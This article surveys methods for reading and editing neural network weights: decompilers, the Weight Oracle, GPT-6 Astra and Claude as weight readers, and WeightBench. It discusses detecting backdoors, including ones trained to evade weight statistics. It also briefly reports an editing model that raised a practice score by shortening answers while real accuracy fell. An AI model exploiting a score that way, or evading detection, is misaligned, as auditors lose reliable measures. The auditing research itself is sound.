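Researchers can generate random programs, compile each one into a network's weights, and train a second network, called a decompiler, to recover the program from those weights. Two teams had done this by 2024. In *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues recovered a fully correct program for 60% of the networks. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen reproduced the original program exactly in more than 30% of cases. More than 70% of their decompiler's programs computed the same function as the original,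 whether or not the code matched.

Compiled weights are an easy case for a decompiler. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own features in the transformer, so most weights are zero and the rest are simple to interpret. A trained transformer usually spreads a variable over many features and uses each feature for several variables. Tracr also lays out its networks in a regular order, so a decompiler can rely on positions that would be arbitrary in a trained network. Every compiled network was built from a short program, but there may be no short program equivalent to a trained network.

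*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) starts from trained transformers instead and uses no learned weight reader. Its method rewrites the whole transformer as a large RASP program, then intervenes on parts of the program to find a small part that reproduces the behaviour on its own. For small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, it often found short, readable programs if the transformers also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The search must be repeated for every network, but it needs no labelled networks, and it tests each program against the network it is meant to explain.

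### Weight Oracles

*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, October 2026) presents a language model that answers questions about another network's weights. The reader is Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. It reads single-block transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. Each network takes four tokens as input and chooses one of ten classes.

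Each row of a weight matrix becomes one token for the language model. A learned linear layer expands the row's 8 or 16 numbers to the 2,048 numbers of an ordinary token, and an added code identifies which matrix the row came from.

The team first tested whether the reader could work out a transformer's output from its weights. When the reader had to simulate a whole feed-forward layer in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45%. Because of the residual connection, a classifier that used only the layer's input was right 45.1% of the time, so the reader had learned to ignore the weights.

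Dividing the work between the reader and ordinary code solved this. The reader multiplies one weight matrix by one vector at a time, in five steps for each run of the transformer, and the code does everything else. With this help, the reader simulated unseen transformers with 99.0% accuracy. This is weak evidence of interpretation, because a program can do the same multiplication exactly, as Kabra and colleagues acknowledge, but the result does show that a language model can learn to use weights as data.

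For the auditing stage, the team trained the reader on about 4,400 small transformers, many with harmless anomalies such as dead neurons, added noise or enlarged attention weights. None had a backdoor, but some had learned a similar shortcut from one token to one class. The reader learned to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether the model has dead neurons, by choosing from a short list of words. To detect backdoors, the team converted the answers to 13 questions into scores and averaged them.

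The oracle had an AUROC of 0.93 on one standard type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The table compares it with two simple statistics on the mixture: the overall size of the weights, and a measure based on the attention weights that a backdoor usually enlarges.

| Type of backdoor | Size of all weights | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
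| Trained to evade weight statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Uses a different part of the network | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Much weaker | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic did better than the oracle on the standard backdoor but no better than guessing on the last two types, where the oracle still had some success. The sample was small. The standard backdoor test used 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, and if the mixture was the same size, each row depends on about a dozen backdoored models.

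Training the oracle to simulate transformers first did not help overall. Its AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.974 on the standard backdoor but fell from 0.774 to 0.496 on the weak one, which is no better than guessing.

At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the oracle also flagged 20% of the clean models. Suppose that 1% of the models in a repository have backdoors. Among 1,000 models, the oracle would catch 9.4 of the 10 bad ones on average and flag 198 of the 990 clean ones. The share of flagged models that are bad would be

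9.4 / (9.4 + 198) = 4.5%.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.95% for half of the flagged models to be bad. A test with 50 clean models cannot measure a rate that low, because one false alarm gives a rate of 2%.

The oracle's answer, such as "large" or "yes", indicates that a statistic is unusual but doesn't identify the backdoor's trigger or the class it leads to. Kabra and colleagues leave open whether a smaller detector trained on the same anomalies would do as well. The oracle also has no built-in symmetry, so its answers may depend on the order of the neurons.

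### General-purpose models as weight readers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could read and write weights without any special training. The paper calls this ability weight-space programming.

Astra received very different kinds of help across the experiments. The following table combines the list of these in Honnibal (2026), *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, with details from Maier (2026), *Weight-Space Programming*. "Code" means Astra could write and run Python to analyse the weights, and "runs" means it could also run the network.

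| Task | Weights | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | none | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | none | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | a recording of one failure | success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play simple video games | 20,000 | none | beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
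| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | code, up to 50 runs | beat trained networks |
| Name the language a small transformer learned | 7.2 million | code | 3 of 3 correct |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | 270 million | code | failed |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | code, 50 runs | score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Honnibal objects that the original summary presents all this as one ability. The only networks Astra handled from the raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights. Every experiment with a language model relied on code, which human engineers also use to analyse weights.

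The game-playing networks were also unusually easy to identify because their inputs correspond to squares on a grid, and the prompt labelled the input channels with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) uses three lines of Python to turn the first layer's weights into a picture of the grid. The picture for Breakout shows the player's paddle as a horizontal line at the bottom.

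Astra did use the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that in a later re-run by the Alan Turing Institute, identification fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within their matrices. The ability is also not limited to the largest models. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports success on one of the examples with an open model of 27 billion parameters.

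Maier notes that when Astra wrote networks from scratch, it designed a program, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and translated it into weights. This is evidence of a different skill from interpreting a trained network, and is closer to what Tracr does.

The sycophancy test is the most relevant to audits because it involves an undesirable trait in a trained language model. Astra failed in all four attempts when it worked from the weights alone. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

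### What the mathematics edit changed

The best-known result is the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat itself. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of the model's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra identified a direction in the residual stream associated with these loops and changed the weights to counteract it. The table gives percentage scores collected by Barry (2026) in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*. GSM8K contains easier mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

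| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| Edited | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

The share of finished answers on MATH-500 rose by 60 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 40, so stopping the loops is enough to explain the whole gain. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with extended reasoning off, its default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues themselves concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability but cannot add an ability the model lacks.

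A short calculation shows how the edit works. A feed-forward layer adds

Σ_k a_k·w_k

to the residual stream, where a_k is the activation of neuron k and w_k is the list of its outgoing weights. Let d be the direction associated with looping. Replacing w_k with w_k − c_k·d for some of the neurons changes the layer's output to

Σ_k a_k·w_k − (Σ_k c_k·a_k)·d.

The edited layer therefore pushes the residual stream away from d by an amount that depends on the activations. According to TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, the edit applies to 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19. Each neuron has 1,024 outgoing weights, so with 64 neurons in each layer, the edit changes 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

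In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, a known technique that adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They found that building the direction from short texts Astra wrote with and without repetition, as Astra did, worked better than using the model's real outputs. Barry replaced most of Astra's search, which took about eight hours, with an optimisation that takes a few minutes. His method stopped the loops while changing an eighth as many weights.

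Some of the original results were also unstable. Astra reached 48.1% on MATH-500 with 50 test runs of the model, but only 14.1% with 25. Maier points out that each budget of test runs was tried only once, so the variation between attempts is unknown.

Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, tested a case with no single obstacle to remove. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to improve the same Qwen model's ability to read documents and solve visual mathematics problems. Every final test used data that Claude had not seen.

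On English documents, the rate of wrong characters fell from 0.67 to 0.36, mainly because the edited model used the expected output format. On Arabic handwriting, which the model reads poorly, one edit lowered the rate from 0.82 to 0.66 and another raised it to 0.90. The better edit made the model more consistent but did not correct its misreadings.

In mathematics, the edits lowered accuracy on the final test from 24.8% to 17.1%. About two thirds of the original model's practice answers had hit a 256-token limit, so Claude made the answers shorter. This raised the practice score, but harder problems needed the missing reasoning. An editor that tries to raise a score can exploit a flaw in that score, whether or not it understands the weights.

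### Real structure, wrong names

A language model can also recognise a familiar type of network without understanding what it computes. Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of CNN image classifiers as plain text. The classifiers had about 125,000 weights, and Claude worked without tools.

For two CIFAR-10 classifiers, Claude named the dataset with about 90% confidence and cited a real pattern in the last layer. The signs of the weights there separate the four vehicle classes (outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 in the standard order) from the six animal classes.

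Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, without changing what the classifier computes for each class. Claude found the group in its new position but still used the standard order to name the classes. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. For example, it identified the outputs for automobile and truck as deer and horse.

Claude made similar mistakes on other datasets. It described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees. It also mistook all three classifiers of fast-food photographs for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

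Most of these tests used a single attempt, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be infeasible for any reader. We also can't infer from the tests how Astra would have done. Still, they show that correctly naming a famous dataset is poor evidence that a reader understood the network.

A metanetwork that is equivariant to the order of the outputs could not make the mistake with the reordered classes. It could still mislabel the classes, but its labels would move with them, so labels that were correct in one order would be correct in every order.

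### Seeing the weights or running the network

General-purpose models can sometimes ignore neuron order even when their design doesn't guarantee it. Liu and Yang trained small tanh networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. Most of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises only when a laboratory value exceeds a threshold. Astra had to describe each network and write a simple formula that reproduces its predictions.

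For two networks with 105 weights, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden neurons and flipped the signs of half of them. Astra found the same relationships, and its estimates of their strength changed from 2.35 to 2.44 and from 1.72 to 1.71. For networks this small, Astra seems to have inferred the function instead of recognising a pattern in the numbers.

Without tools, Astra was less reliable on larger networks. It recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it recovered the threshold in all three attempts, but an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three.

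With a tool for running calculations, Astra succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well in the attempts where the tool gave access only to the network's predictions, so seeing the weights added nothing. The useful skill was designing experiments, and simple programs can do some of that too. One script found a group of patients with distorted predictions in less than a second, although it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

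This result supports the case for probing, but it was obtained on smooth functions of at most 20 inputs, which have no rare triggers that probes could miss.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a broader test, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The models being tested may analyse the weights with code, but each task limits how often they can run the network, and the reading tasks don't allow it at all. The benchmark also reorders or rotates the networks' internal features without changing their function, so remembering where something is in a published network does not help.

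Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

score = G · e^(−2.23·D) · (1 − 0.1·u) · (1 − 0.1·c).

G is the accuracy or the share of the possible improvement, D is the loss in other abilities, u is the size of the edit and c is the share of the computing budget used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers other abilities by 10 points scores at most 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
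|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, so that row is not a fair comparison. On the 38 tasks that both attempted, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.568 and Claude 0.546. These scores are lower bounds because any run the automatic audit flagged for a possible rule violation counts as zero until a person reviews it. This affected 11 of Claude's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38. The results also leave out the strongest Claude models because the evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1 was still under way.

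The high reading scores fit the earlier demonstrations. The low score for recognising impossible edits is a warning for auditors. In these tasks, Claude did about as well as guessing at telling whether a network lacks an ability or has one that something is blocking, and an audit for hidden abilities depends on the same distinction.

### How these readers compare with equivariant metanetworks

| | Equivariant metanetworks | Weight Oracle | General-purpose models |
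|---|---|---|---|
| Networks needed for training | hundreds to tens of thousands | about 4,400 | none |
| Largest networks read | about 100 million weights | about 2,000 weights | 172,000 weights unaided, billions with code |
| Same answer for every neuron order | guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Form of answer | score, label or new weights | word from a fixed list | free text, code or new weights |

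General-purpose models have a large advantage in training data. Nobody has to build a model zoo for them, and a new question requires only a new prompt. But when the network they are reading is unfamiliar, as with the satellite images, they may substitute something they learned in their own training.

All three approaches are weak on unseen cases. The Weight Oracle has the most direct evidence on backdoors, because it detected types absent from its training. The equivariant detectors for image classifiers scored nearly perfectly, but they had trained on every attack in the test. A fair comparison would train both on the same harmless anomalies and test them on the same new backdoors.

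A program or formula is the easiest answer for an auditor to check, because anyone can run it and compare its outputs with the network's. Liu and Yang did this for every formula that Astra wrote. However, agreement on the tested inputs does not prove that the network uses the same steps.

Free text is harder to check. A statement such as "this feature favours output 4" can be checked against the weights, but checking "output 4 means frog" requires images. A bare score can be checked only over many networks with known answers, which gives no way to tell whether the score for a particular network is correct.

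### Combining the two

An equivariant metanetwork could supply the input to a language model. The Weight Oracle turns each row of weights into a token with a linear layer, so the number of tokens grows with the network, and Kabra and colleagues expect this to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. The hierarchical graph metanetwork pools a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters into 43 nodes, one for each layer or similar component. Each node could become a token, and the language model could read the tokens in sequence because the pooling has already removed the neuron order.

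Merging the neurons in a layer into one node would prevent the language model from referring to a particular neuron, which it may need to do to describe a mechanism. Keeping a token for each neuron would solve that problem but make the input much longer. The language model would also have to treat these tokens as an unordered set, or the neuron order would affect its answers again.

A language model with a calculator could also use a metanetwork as a tool, without joint training. For example, the metanetwork could rank suspicious models or matrices, and the language model could then run its own experiments on the highest-ranked ones. This might also make false alarms less of a problem, if the experiments were reliable enough to dismiss them.

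None of the systems described here combines the two approaches in either way. Joint training would still need networks with reliable written explanations. Compiled programs and planted anomalies can provide these, but both are much simpler than the trained models that auditors want to understand.
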